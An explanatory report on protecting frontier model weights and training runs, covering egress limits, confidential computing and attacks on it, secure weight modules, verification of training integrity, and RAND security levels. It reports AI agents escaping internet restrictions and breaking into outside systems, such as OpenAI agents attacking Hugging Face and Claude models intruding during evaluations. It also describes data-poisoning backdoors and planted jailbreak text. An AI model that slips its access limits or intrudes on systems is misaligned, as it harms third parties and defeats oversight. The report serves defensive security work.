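Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the company's more than 100 new security controls. The company called its limits on outgoing data "preliminary" and didn't say what they were. It expected to lower them over time until stealing the weights without detection would be very difficult, so they were presumably not that low yet. Work on the limits had already helped its engineers detect intrusions, because they had to learn how data leaves the company's systems.

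Under Anthropic's two-party control, an employee who needs access to model weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get approval from a second person. The access expires automatically. Anthropic also introduced an allowlist for software on its employees' devices and required additional reviews for some changes to sensitive code. X-Force Red altered a training project with a single stolen access token, and such a review makes that harder.

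The ASL-3 standard is meant to stop most attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies. It excludes state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten other groups with state-level resources. It also excludes "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Two-party control may well stop some of these insiders, but Anthropic did not claim that the standard protects against them. Anthropic also still had to reduce the number of exceptions to its own controls.

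RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insiders. RAND expects that developers can introduce them within six to 12 months. SL3 is a level on RAND's own scale and doesn't correspond exactly to ASL-3, despite the similar name.

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes research clusters that could connect only to approved internet addresses. Access to storage with model weights required approval from several people and expired after a set time. But a list of approved addresses doesn't limit the amount of data sent, so an intruder who can use one of those addresses may be able to send as much as the connection will carry.

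Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company now blocks all outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and has reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that contain weights. Blocking by default makes engineers less likely to leave a connection open by oversight, because they have to open each one deliberately.

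### Training that needs outside networks

Researchers want to change their code and start a new experiment within minutes, but strict controls require reviews and approvals that delay them. In 2024, OpenAI wrote that allowing exceptions was sometimes vital, with other safeguards to compensate. Even if each exception is reasonable, a single one could give an intruder a path to the weights.

Reinforcement learning with tools intensifies the conflict. The model learns by carrying out tasks, such as fixing a program or finding information, and may need to run code, install packages or search the web. The training system therefore runs code that no person has reviewed, close to machines that hold the latest weights, and it has a legitimate reason to contact outside networks for some tasks. OpenAI acknowledged in its May 2024 proposals that network isolation does not suit internet-facing tools.

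After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in internal research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the jobs one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

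OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for code that a model writes, and has designed its network controls so that a single compromised job or service does not open a path to the internet. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, and OpenAI says the security work as a whole has caused great cost and delay to its research. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access.

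Anthropic had a similar problem in three evaluations run in a third party's environment. Claude models broke into real computer systems because someone had mistakenly left internet access open. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused training in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and had resumed most of it by the end of August.

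Neither company reported that weights had left its network in these incidents. An egress limit might not have prevented the attacks, because commands that break into another company's server can be very short. The limit can still protect the weights while a model uses tools, if the developer runs the model on machines subject to the limit, runs the tools on other machines that hold no weights, and allows only text to pass between them. A low limit can still allow web searches, because they send little data.

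Thiergart and colleagues would go further and disconnect the entire training network from the internet. Experiments that the model writes would run outside the weight enclaves but within the closed network, and outside data would have to pass through a screening area before entering. A model in training could search stored copies of web pages, but not the live web.

According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company doubted in May 2026 that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype isolated environments and run workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, but had done little work on the accompanying physical security. It has not published the results. It plans to move some systems that run finished models into isolated environments soon, but has announced no such plan for training.

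## What does confidential computing add to a training cluster?

Encryption protects stored checkpoints and network traffic, but not the decrypted weights that the accelerators calculate with. Confidential computing is meant to protect those weights by running the job inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and from the operator's administrators.

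On AI servers, the TEE is usually a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that it keeps from the host operating system and the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

This would block several of the attacks described earlier. An administrator who copies the host memory gets only encrypted data, and so does an intruder who reads it through a baseboard management controller. Someone who escapes from another customer's container and takes over the host can't read the weights either. But if an intruder gets code into the training job itself, that code runs inside the TEE with the same access as the rest of the job.

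### A protected start-up

Suppose a training run has crashed and a server needs to reload an encrypted checkpoint. The developer's key management service releases the key only after the server proves which firmware and software it is running, a process called attestation.

1. The processor measures the software as it loads, which means computing a digital fingerprint of it. A common method updates a running value *m* with each new component *x*, using the rule *m* ← H(*m*, *x*), where H is a cryptographic hash function. The final value depends on every component and on their order, so a single altered file changes it. The GPU separately measures its own state. According to *PAL\*M* (2026), an NVIDIA H100 attests to its boot code, its firmware and whether it is in confidential mode.
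2. The processor and the GPU sign their measurements. Certificates link the signing keys to the manufacturers.
3. A verifier checks the signatures and compares the measurements with approved values. For the GPU, as *EnclaveX* (2026) describes, it identifies the driver and firmware versions and requests the matching reference values from NVIDIA. The developer has to supply the approved values for its own training software.
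4. If everything matches, the key service releases the key. The virtual machine decrypts the checkpoint in protected memory and sends the weights to the GPU over an encrypted connection.

All this can happen automatically, so nobody has to approve each reload. A stolen password is also less useful, because the key service checks the software as well as the account.

The last step has a weakness, however. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert an attested connection, so that the sender checks a genuine server but encrypts its data for a compromised one. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. A key service using such a connection might therefore send the checkpoint key to the compromised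 server.

### Who the developer still has to trust

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) lists whom its design does and does not trust. It doesn't trust the infrastructure provider, the host operating system, the hypervisor or the network. It does trust Intel, NVIDIA and the service that verifies Intel's reports. A training cluster adds several more parties:

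| Trusted party | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Intel or AMD | A flaw or leaked signing key lets an unprotected machine pass as a protected one |
| NVIDIA | Faulty GPU hardware or firmware exposes the weights |
| Verifier | It accepts a false report |
| Administrators of the key service | They release the key to an intruder |
| Staff who approve measurements | They approve altered software |
| Training code and its libraries | They copy or change the weights |
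| People with physical access | They attach a device to the server |

The training code is probably the hardest of these to check, because it includes so many third-party packages. A measurement identifies the code a machine loaded but does not show whether that code is safe. If a poisoned package gets into the approved image, the key service will still give that image the key. A script the job fetches after start-up may not appear in the measurements. Researchers also change their code often, and each change to the measured software requires a new approved value.

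Outsiders can't easily check the manufacturers' part either. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of NVIDIA's system, describes it as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. A government might also compel a chip maker to hand over signing keys. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of a company that uses TEEs, raises this possibility but calls it speculative.

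Confidential computing is most useful to a developer that rents its servers, because the developer no longer has to trust the provider's administrators with readable weights. A developer that owns its cluster can use confidential computing to reduce how many of its own staff could read the weights.

### From one processor to a rack

Protecting the CPU alone does little to secure a large training run, because the accelerators hold the weights. NVIDIA first offered confidential computing on GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025). The GPU must be paired with a CPU that also supports confidential computing, and the two encrypt the data they exchange. *C8s* (2026) explains that attestation still starts with the CPU.

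Several GPUs are harder to protect than a single one because they have to exchange gradients. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) points out that these exchanges are large and happen more often than transfers of input from the processor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) stated that existing GPU confidential computing did not yet support multi-GPU jobs. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, can encrypt the NVLink traffic between GPUs, so a server with eight B200s, like those in the Lablup cluster, can run one protected job on all its GPUs.

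In January 2026, NVIDIA announced that its Vera Rubin NVL72 would extend this protection to the whole 72-GPU rack. Nobody seems to have published independent measurements of it yet.

Most large training runs need many racks, and traffic between servers is still a problem. On the B200 system tested in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network card, so the data has to pass through CPU memory on both servers.

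It is uncertain how much this detour would slow training, because Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across servers. They did measure the connection between the processor and a GPU, which carried 3.5 to 10 GB per second with encryption, depending on the test, and 51.6 GB per second without it. If 256 GPUs evenly split the 2 TB of gradients of a trillion-weight model, each would have 7.8 GB to send, which would take 0.15 seconds without encryption and 0.8 to 2.2 seconds with it. The software can send some of this data while it computes, but the remaining delay would recur at every training step. Encryption would also slow the transfer of weights to inference machines during reinforcement learning.

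A newer standard, TDISP, is meant to bring network cards and GPUs inside the protected area so that they can exchange data directly again. The system that Asad and Grunseid tested did not yet have the hardware and drivers for this.

Other vendors' accelerators are harder to assess. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists AMD's MI300 with SEV-SNP and Amazon's Nitro and Trainium among the hardware developers can use today. But SEV-SNP is a feature of AMD's server processors, so it doesn't by itself show that the weights are protected inside an MI300. According to the forum post, Nitro isn't a hardware TEE in the usual sense, because it doesn't encrypt memory and customers have to trust Amazon. Nitro may help a developer limit what its own staff can see, but it wouldn't protect the weights from an Amazon employee with physical access.

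### What it costs

Asad and Grunseid ran the same jobs with and without confidential computing on one server with eight B200s. The table shows how much longer each training step took with confidential computing, and how much less text the system produced in the same time during inference.

| Job | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Training, 41 billion weights, 16-bit | 13% |
| Training, mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion weights | 11% |
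| Training, 41 billion weights, 8-bit | 24% |
| Inference, 229 billion weights, four GPUs | 1.5% |
| Inference, same model, eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Inference, same model, eight GPUs, short answers | 14% |
| Inference, 8 billion weights, one GPU, unmodified software | 34–39% |

Confidential computing barely affected the GPUs' arithmetic. Training slowed down because the GPUs had to encrypt what they sent each other, which reduced transfer speeds by about 11% to 18%. Better software can't remove this slowdown, though a layout that needs less communication can reduce it. The 8-bit result may not be typical, since that job was slower than the 16-bit one even without encryption.

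The largest inference slowdown, by contrast, was mostly a software problem. Normally, the GPU starts on the next token while the CPU reads the previous one. In confidential mode, the unmodified software made the GPU wait for each read to finish. After Asad and Grunseid changed how the software handled these reads, the slowdown on a single GPU fell to about 1% in most tests.

If the 13% slowdown applied throughout the 1,294 hours of training that Lablup studied, the run would take about a week longer. That delay would be reasonable for a developer worried about its cloud provider, but the slowdown could be greater across 60 servers. Confidential mode also disables some of the tools that engineers use to find out why a GPU is slow, because those tools could leak protected data.

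Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so their measurements are independent of NVIDIA, but their employer may have an interest in the technology. They write that NVIDIA also reports a low single-digit slowdown for inference, but they cite no NVIDIA figure for training. They did not test whether the protection withstands an attack.

### TEE.fail

The processor's memory encryption has a weakness that researchers exploited several times in 2025. The encrypted value *C* of some data *d* depends only on the data, its address *a* in memory and a key *K*:

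*C* = E<sub>*K*</sub>(*a*, *d*)

The same data at the same address therefore encrypts to the same value until the key changes. Someone who watches the memory traffic can learn which encrypted value corresponds to which data, and recognise that data later without knowing *K*.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used this to recover secret keys from Intel and AMD servers with DDR5, the current type of server memory. They first disclosed the attack in October 2025. They placed an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot, and connected it to a second-hand instrument that recorded the traffic. The equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for such a set-up.

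The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) puts the attack time at three minutes, while the forum post puts it at about 15.

Chuang and colleagues recovered the Provisioning Certification Key, which is used to authenticate a machine's attestation reports, from fully updated Intel machines with Intel's highest trust status. With this key, they could sign false reports for a computer with no protection. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they recovered signing keys from a program running inside a confidential virtual machine.

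They also bypassed NVIDIA's attestation without breaking into a GPU. They presented a genuine GPU report from another computer as their own, and the false Intel report made the combination look valid. A key service that accepted both reports would release the checkpoint key to a machine whose owner could read everything.

The attacker might not have to enter the developer's data centre. They could buy a server of the same type, extract its key at home, and use that key to sign the false report. To prevent this, Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only specific processors in places known to be secure. This is fairly easy for a training cluster, because the developer or its provider can list every server in advance. The attacker would then need physical access to one of the listed servers, which is much harder to get in a guarded building, though still possible for a technician working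 there.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security announcement, lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected, but states that the technology is not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. AMD took the same position, and SC Media reported that neither company planned a fix. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings, according to CyberInsider.

The encryption is built into the chip, so Intel can't repair it with an update. An older Intel technology for personal computers encrypted the same data differently each time, but it could protect only 512 MB of memory. Intel discontinued it, partly because it reduced performance. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic for now.

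### Later attacks

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., 2026) disclosed a cheaper physical attack in September 2026. The attack uses an interposer that stops selected data from reaching the memory, so the processor later reads an old value as if it were new. Encryption doesn't reveal this because the old value still decrypts correctly. Earlier DDR5 interposers were easier to notice because they had to slow the memory down, but this one runs at the memory's full speed.

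The interposer costs less than $200, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. The attacker again needs control of the server's software and brief physical access. On Intel TDX, the researchers took full control of a protected virtual machine and forged attestation reports, while the effect on AMD's technology was more limited. Both companies again replied that physical attacks were out of scope.

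Several other attacks on AMD processors need no physical access, so they matter more for an intruder working over a network. One of them, Fabricked, became public in April 2026. An attacker who controls the motherboard firmware can stop the processor from setting up its memory protection, while the processor still reports success. The attacker can then read and change the virtual machine's memory or forge its attestation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the attack worked every time on Zen 5 processors. AMD has released firmware updates for it.

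In May, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) described how software alone could extract the secret from which AMD's older EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. In September, XCA's *Mior* (2026) described another attack, which redirects the security processor's memory traffic to a device the attacker controls, with much the same result as Fabricked.

These findings weaken the case for relying on attestation alone, especially if the server's firmware may be compromised. Confidential computing is still useful because an intruder who has taken over only the host operating system must also find and exploit a flaw in the processor or its firmware. A developer can install updates against the software attacks but has to rely on guards, locked racks and server inspections to prevent physical ones.

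### Secure weight modules

Gekker and colleagues also discuss a secure weight module (SWM), a device designed to withstand attacks by the most capable states. Their agenda, which draws on interviews and a workshop with experts from industry, government and civil society, ranks confidential computing fourth in importance among its security priorities and the SWM eighth.

An SWM would store a model's weights and run the model inside one tamper-resistant enclosure. It would have no operating system or hypervisor for an intruder to take over. Users could send it inputs and receive outputs, but they would have no command for reading the weights. The proposed chip keeps the weights in write-once storage, separate from the memory for inputs and results. A monitor would check that the chip performs only permitted operations, and the enclosure would erase its secrets if someone tried to open it.

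Nobody has built a complete SWM. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates of 18 months to four years for developing enclosures that could resist attacks by a state, and expect the full module to be several years from production. The module would also have to keep the slowdown acceptable, for example below 10%. Even a perfect module would not stop someone from training an imitation on the model's answers.

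The proposed SWM design doesn't suit training, because a write-once store can't hold weights that change at every step. Training also needs gradients and optimizer state, and the accelerators have to exchange large amounts of data that reveal a lot about the model, which is the kind of output an SWM is meant to prevent. Gekker and colleagues leave open whether a module could have functions other than inference, but a module for training would need a very different chip.

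Petrie and colleagues propose a design closer to what training needs. They would put an ordinary AI chip and all its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure, with a second processor that encrypts whatever leaves the enclosure. The weights could change freely inside, and enclosed chips could exchange encrypted gradients. To insert an interposer, an attacker would have to open the enclosure, which would erase its keys. This too is only a proposal, and they expect that early versions may have to compromise on security.

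## Can a developer prove that a training run was not tampered with?

A model in training has no fixed hash (a short digital fingerprint) to check copies against, as a finished model does. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) conclude in *AI Integrity* that this makes integrity much harder to verify during training than afterwards.

One remedy would be to keep a snapshot of every step, with the weights, gradients, optimizer state, settings, random seeds and training data. Banerjee and Aarne expect this to create major storage problems. At 12 bytes per weight, a checkpoint of the largest K2-Horizon model takes about 4.5 TB, so saving a checkpoint at each of its 450,000 steps would take about two million terabytes. Storing a 32-byte hash of each checkpoint instead would take 14 MB in total, but nobody can recover the weights from a hash.

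No published method can yet prove that a complete frontier training run was free of tampering. Signed checkpoints and hardware records require fairly little extra computation, but they leave the training calculations largely unchecked. Re-running the training or proving it cryptographically checks those calculations but requires much more computation.

### Signed and linked checkpoints

A training job can link its checkpoints by including the previous hash in each new one. When it saves checkpoint *c*<sub>t</sub>, it computes

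*h*<sub>t</sub> = H(*h*<sub>t−1</sub>, *c*<sub>t</sub>, *d*<sub>t</sub>)

where H is a hash function and *d*<sub>t</sub> is a record of the data, code and settings used since the last checkpoint. The job signs the result and sends it to a log outside the cluster that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. Before resuming after a crash, the job compares the checkpoint in storage with the latest entry.

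An intruder who can write only to the storage then can't replace a checkpoint unnoticed. Even an older, genuine checkpoint would fail the check, because it doesn't match the latest entry. But this assumes the intruder controls neither the signing key nor the job. If the intruder changes the training code, the job calculates altered weights and signs them.

The company Gensyn hashed the training state after every step of Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights. According to figures in *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), hashing took about six seconds per step, on top of about 22 seconds for the step itself. The servers had to copy the state out of the GPUs first, and Gensyn expects that hashing it on the GPUs would remove nearly all of the delay. A developer could also hash only every hundredth state, which at the same speed would add about 0.3% to the training time.

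### Records from the hardware

A developer can also have the hardware record which code and data a training run used and which weights it produced. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, and the start-up Mithril Security built a proof of concept using Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), security chips found on most server motherboards. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes how it works.

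When the server starts, the system measures its software, much as it would to attest a confidential virtual machine. The TPM then binds these measurements to the training procedure, the input data and the resulting weights in one certificate. A verifier who has the data can hash it and check the hash against the certificate.

The verifier has to trust the TPM and the people who approved the software. The proof of concept ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud with a virtual TPM, so the verifier also has to trust Microsoft. It covered only fine-tuning on public data, and no third party had audited it. The announcement doesn't give the size of the models or the slowdown.

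A hash identifies a dataset but doesn't show whether it is clean, so Aguirre and Millet go too far when they write that a verifier could confirm that the fine-tuning introduced no backdoors. They acknowledge elsewhere that the project doesn't yet detect poisoned models or datasets. A record of the software that a server loaded also doesn't show that the contents of its memory stayed correct while it ran.

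For a large run, thousands of accelerators would have to contribute to one consistent record. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this as an open problem. Verifying the dataset is especially hard because only some of the accelerators may read it. For example, an accelerator that holds only the middle layers of a model receives intermediate results instead of text.

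### Why a re-run gives different numbers

A verifier can check the calculations directly by loading a checkpoint, repeating the recorded steps with the same data, code and random numbers, and comparing the result with the next checkpoint. The two can match exactly on the same type of machine with the right settings. On another type of GPU, they usually differ slightly even without tampering.

The main cause, as in the hardware-triggered backdoors, is that chips add numbers in different orders and so round differently. When computing *a* × *b* + *c*, some chips round only once, at the end, while others round after each operation. Some treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero. Chips may also generate different random numbers from the same seed, and the order of the training data can depend on how many accelerators share the work. Each training step starts from the previous result, so the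 two sets of weights grow further apart.

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) removed the differences between GPUs' results by calculating with more precision than necessary and then rounding. This works unless the two results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If one GPU calculates 2.4999 and another 2.5001, for example, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The original trainer therefore records which way it rounded in such close cases, and the verifier rounds the same way.

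Three types of NVIDIA GPU then produced exactly the same weights. The largest model tested was GPT-2, with 117 million weights, and it was only fine-tuned. The GPUs calculated in 64 bits to get 32-bit results, which is far more precision than developers of large models normally use.

Gensyn instead uses a software library, RepOps, that makes every chip perform the operations in the same order. According to *Verde* (2025), RepOps slows large matrix multiplications by less than 30%. The slowdown was much greater when Gensyn used it for all of Open-1B's pre-training, which took 29.5 days on 48 H100 GPUs. Ordinary optimised software would have been about five times as fast on the same cluster. Gensyn had already reduced the slowdown by training with 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, RepOps was about 12 times slower than the ordinary software on a single server.

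In return, anyone can repeat a step of the run on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same bits. Going by Gensyn's measurements, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes to repeat one step and more than two years to repeat the whole run. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to check different steps.

If two parties have each done the whole run and disagree about the result, they can find the step where they first differed by comparing their hashes halfway through the run, then halfway through the part where the disagreement must have begun, and so on. For a run of 85,000 steps, this takes about 17 comparisons, and a referee has to repeat only the disputed step. But the method requires at least twice the computation of the original run, because at least two parties have to do all the training.

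Gensyn could invite volunteers because it published its data and checkpoints. For a secret model, every machine that re-runs part of the training is another place where someone could steal the weights. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest using a data centre that both sides trust, but they consider this difficult to achieve.

### Re-running a random sample

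*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model but aren't allowed to see its weights. The company divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers and a few steps, and saves and hashes the state at the edges of each block. The customer later chooses some blocks, and a trusted execution environment at the company re-runs them and reports whether the results match. The customer has to trust this environment but never receives the weights.

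Keeping these records slowed the fine-tuning of a model with 14 billion weights by 11% to 28%, depending on block size. The records took up 179 to 304 GB of storage for every 2,048 training examples, so a million examples would need at least 87 TB.

Sampling saves a lot of computing, but it can miss a small change. If an attacker alters *k* of *N* segments and the verifier re-runs *m* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one altered segment is about

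1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)<sup>*k*</sup>

Suppose a developer divides a run into 1,000 segments and re-runs 50 chosen at random. If an attacker altered one segment, the developer has a 5% chance of re-running it. If the attacker altered 20, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%.

| Altered segments, out of 1,000 | 50 re-run | 200 re-run | 500 re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
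| 1 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 5 | 23% | 67% | 97% |
| 20 | 64% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | Over 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

These figures assume that re-running an altered segment always reveals the change. They also assume that the attacker doesn't know which segments the verifier will choose, so the verifier should choose them only after the developer has committed to all the hashes.

An attacker who knows about the checks will alter as few segments as possible. To have a 95% chance of catching a single altered segment, a verifier would have to re-run 950 of the 1,000, nearly doubling the computation needed for the run. Later training tends to erase earlier changes, which makes the last few segments better targets. A verifier should therefore always re-run those and sample the rest at random.

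Some checks can cover the whole run. For example, the verifier can compare the hash of every data batch with the approved dataset, because this takes much less computation than repeating the training.

### Differences small enough to pass

If a re-run doesn't reproduce the exact bits, the verifier has to accept differences up to some small limit, and an attacker can try to stay within it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) measures the difference relative to how far the weights moved during that segment of training. Suppose the limit is 1% and an attacker uses all of it in each of 1,000 segments, always pushing the weights in the same direction. If every segment moves the weights about equally far, the pushes add up to about ten segments' worth of movement, although later training may undo some of it.

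Re-running more segments would not help, because each one would pass. A verifier could check whether the differences consistently point in the same direction, which ordinary rounding errors are less likely to do.

The room this gives an attacker depends on the precision of the numbers. *TAO* (2025) measured how much the results of individual operations differ between devices for three models, including one with 8 billion weights. The differences were typically between 10<sup>−6</sup> and 10<sup>−5</sup> and did not build up from layer to layer. An attacker would have to coordinate many tiny changes to alter a model's answer while staying within such limits.

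Jin and colleagues found much larger differences with bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. To check the answers of finished models, they needed a tolerance wide enough for an attacker to exploit. Using 32-bit numbers reduced the differences by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. In their training tests, the errors in the weights stayed small even with bfloat16, though they grew as the blocks got longer. It is still uncertain what an attacker could achieve within the tolerance over hundreds of thousands of steps. If the verifier can reproduce every bit, as with Open-1B, no tolerance is needed, which is the best argument for accepting the slowdown.

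### Faked training logs

An attacker might also invent a training history that passes the checks. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed a way for developers to show that they had trained a model. The developer keeps checkpoints and a log of the data and settings, and a verifier re-runs selected steps and accepts small differences. The scheme is secure only if faking a log takes at least as much computing as honest training.

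Later papers showed that producing a false training history can take less computation than training honestly. The attacker in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) has the final weights and the dataset, and alters the data so that a false history appears to lead to those weights. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes an attacker who trains honestly for a few steps, then reaches the final weights in a single step with specially prepared data.

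These attacks were meant to support false claims about who trained a model, but an intruder who had replaced a model's weights could try the same methods to fake a plausible training history for the new ones. A verifier can look for sudden jumps in the weights or unusual changes in the loss. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests that developers commit to the settings and data batches before training starts, so that nobody can adapt them afterwards.

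This doesn't work as well for reinforcement learning, where the model generates some of its own training data during the run. The developer would have to log that data as it appears, and a verifier would have to check that the model generated it.

### Cryptographic proofs

A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a calculation was correct without revealing the weights or the data. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that identifies the exact weights. Software then translates the training step into a large set of equations and generates a proof that the weights, the data and all the intermediate results satisfy them. Anyone can check the proof within seconds. The verifier relies on cryptographic assumptions and doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer.

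Generating the proof is very slow, however. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares the existing systems. The largest models it lists with proven training steps have 13 billion weights, and the proof covers only LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, proving one step takes 122 to 249 seconds on an A100 GPU, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving a 30-day run would take about 82 years on the same hardware. A developer could prove many steps in parallel, but would still have to pay for all the computing.

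Proving ordinary training, in which all the weights change, is harder still. A system called Kaizen does this for VGG-11, a small image classifier. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one training step takes about 15 minutes to prove, while Srivastava and colleagues report 22 minutes for a batch of 16 inputs.

The systems that Xia and colleagues measured also replace the model's floating-point numbers with whole numbers or fixed-point fractions. A proof of that calculation would not show that the original floating-point run was correct, so the developer would have to train the model with the same simplified arithmetic.

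In Liang and colleagues' method, the developer proves a finished model's score on test texts rather than proving the training steps. The developer commits to the checkpoint before an auditor chooses the texts, so it can't adapt the model to them. For a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. But this is still a behavioural test, so a model with a backdoor can pass if the auditor's texts don't contain the trigger.

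### Malicious data and code in a faithful record

Even a perfect proof shows only that the developer used the approved data, code and settings. If an attacker corrupted any of these before the developer approved them, the proof would still be valid, and the model could contain a backdoor.

An attacker may need to corrupt only a small amount of training data. Banerjee and Aarne cite research from Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They also report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained on it, and that it later helped users bypass the model's safeguards. A hash-linked record of that training run could have been accurate even though the data contained the planted text.

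Re-running a step also can't expose malicious code if the verifier uses the same altered library. Gensyn describes RepOps as proprietary, so outsiders may not be able to inspect all the software behind an audit of Open-1B. An independently written library would make the check stronger, and it should produce exactly the same bits if it followed the same rules for rounding and the order of operations.

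The developer also has to fix the source of random numbers, because it is the only thing the attacker changes in the white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues. RepOps calculates each random number from a seed and a position, so a verifier can reproduce all of them. An attacker would have much less freedom to choose the numbers if someone outside the training team picked the seed at random after the developer had committed to the code.

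An accurate record still helps if someone later discovers malicious data or code. The developer can find which runs used it and at which step it first appeared, then restart from an earlier checkpoint. For this to work, the record has to include how the developer prepared the data. Banerjee and Aarne recommend logging every filter and modification, and requiring several people to approve changes to a dataset.

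## How well protected are developers' training platforms today?

In December 2026, the best public estimate placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. At that level, a developer's weights are reasonably safe from criminals but not from a capable state. The estimate comes from unnamed sources, and there seems to be no comparable public estimate for any other developer.

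### RAND's five levels

RAND introduced the levels in its 2024 report on model weights. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 professional hackers working alone, SL3 criminal groups and insiders, SL4 most state-sponsored groups, and SL5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The report also outlines protections for each level. These outlines are preliminary, and the protections only roughly achieve each level, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report.

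SL4 differs from SL3 mainly in protecting against states as well as criminals. Leading cyber powers can run so many operations at once that a developer may need SL4 even if it is just one of their many targets.

A developer needs SL5 once a state is willing to spend years and up to $1 billion to obtain the developer's models. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the state can also use infrastructure and access it has built up over decades. For example, it might already have access to a supplier before the developer buys anything from that supplier.

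In its study of algorithmic secrets, RAND found that the lower security levels mostly extend ordinary company security, while the higher ones require increasingly isolated systems and facilities. RAND thinks most frontier developers might already use the lower-level measures. The requirements for protecting model weights follow much the same pattern.

RAND's security levels grade protection against theft. An attacker can alter training code without stealing anything, so even a high level is fairly weak evidence that the developer would notice tampering.

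### Requirements for SL3 and SL5

Two documents from 2026 turn SL3 and SL5 into lists of controls. Both adapt SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. RAND wrote the SL3 document. The SL5 document comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that brings together security staff from AI developers, chip makers, data centre operators and government.

| | RAND's SL3 framework | SL5 Task Force's draft standard |
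|---|---|---|
| Published | August 2026 | March 2026 |
| Attackers it should stop | Organised criminals and insiders | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations |
| Contents | 262 controls against 31 attack methods | 43 controls in 10 families |
| Timetable | Six to 12 months | Ready by 2028 or 2029 |

Thiergart and colleagues have a shorter list than RAND, but it is no easier to meet. They include only requirements that take years to prepare, and they also expect a developer to meet most of the controls in existing high-security standards. RAND selected controls that a developer can introduce step by step, to counter attack methods that it considers highly feasible.

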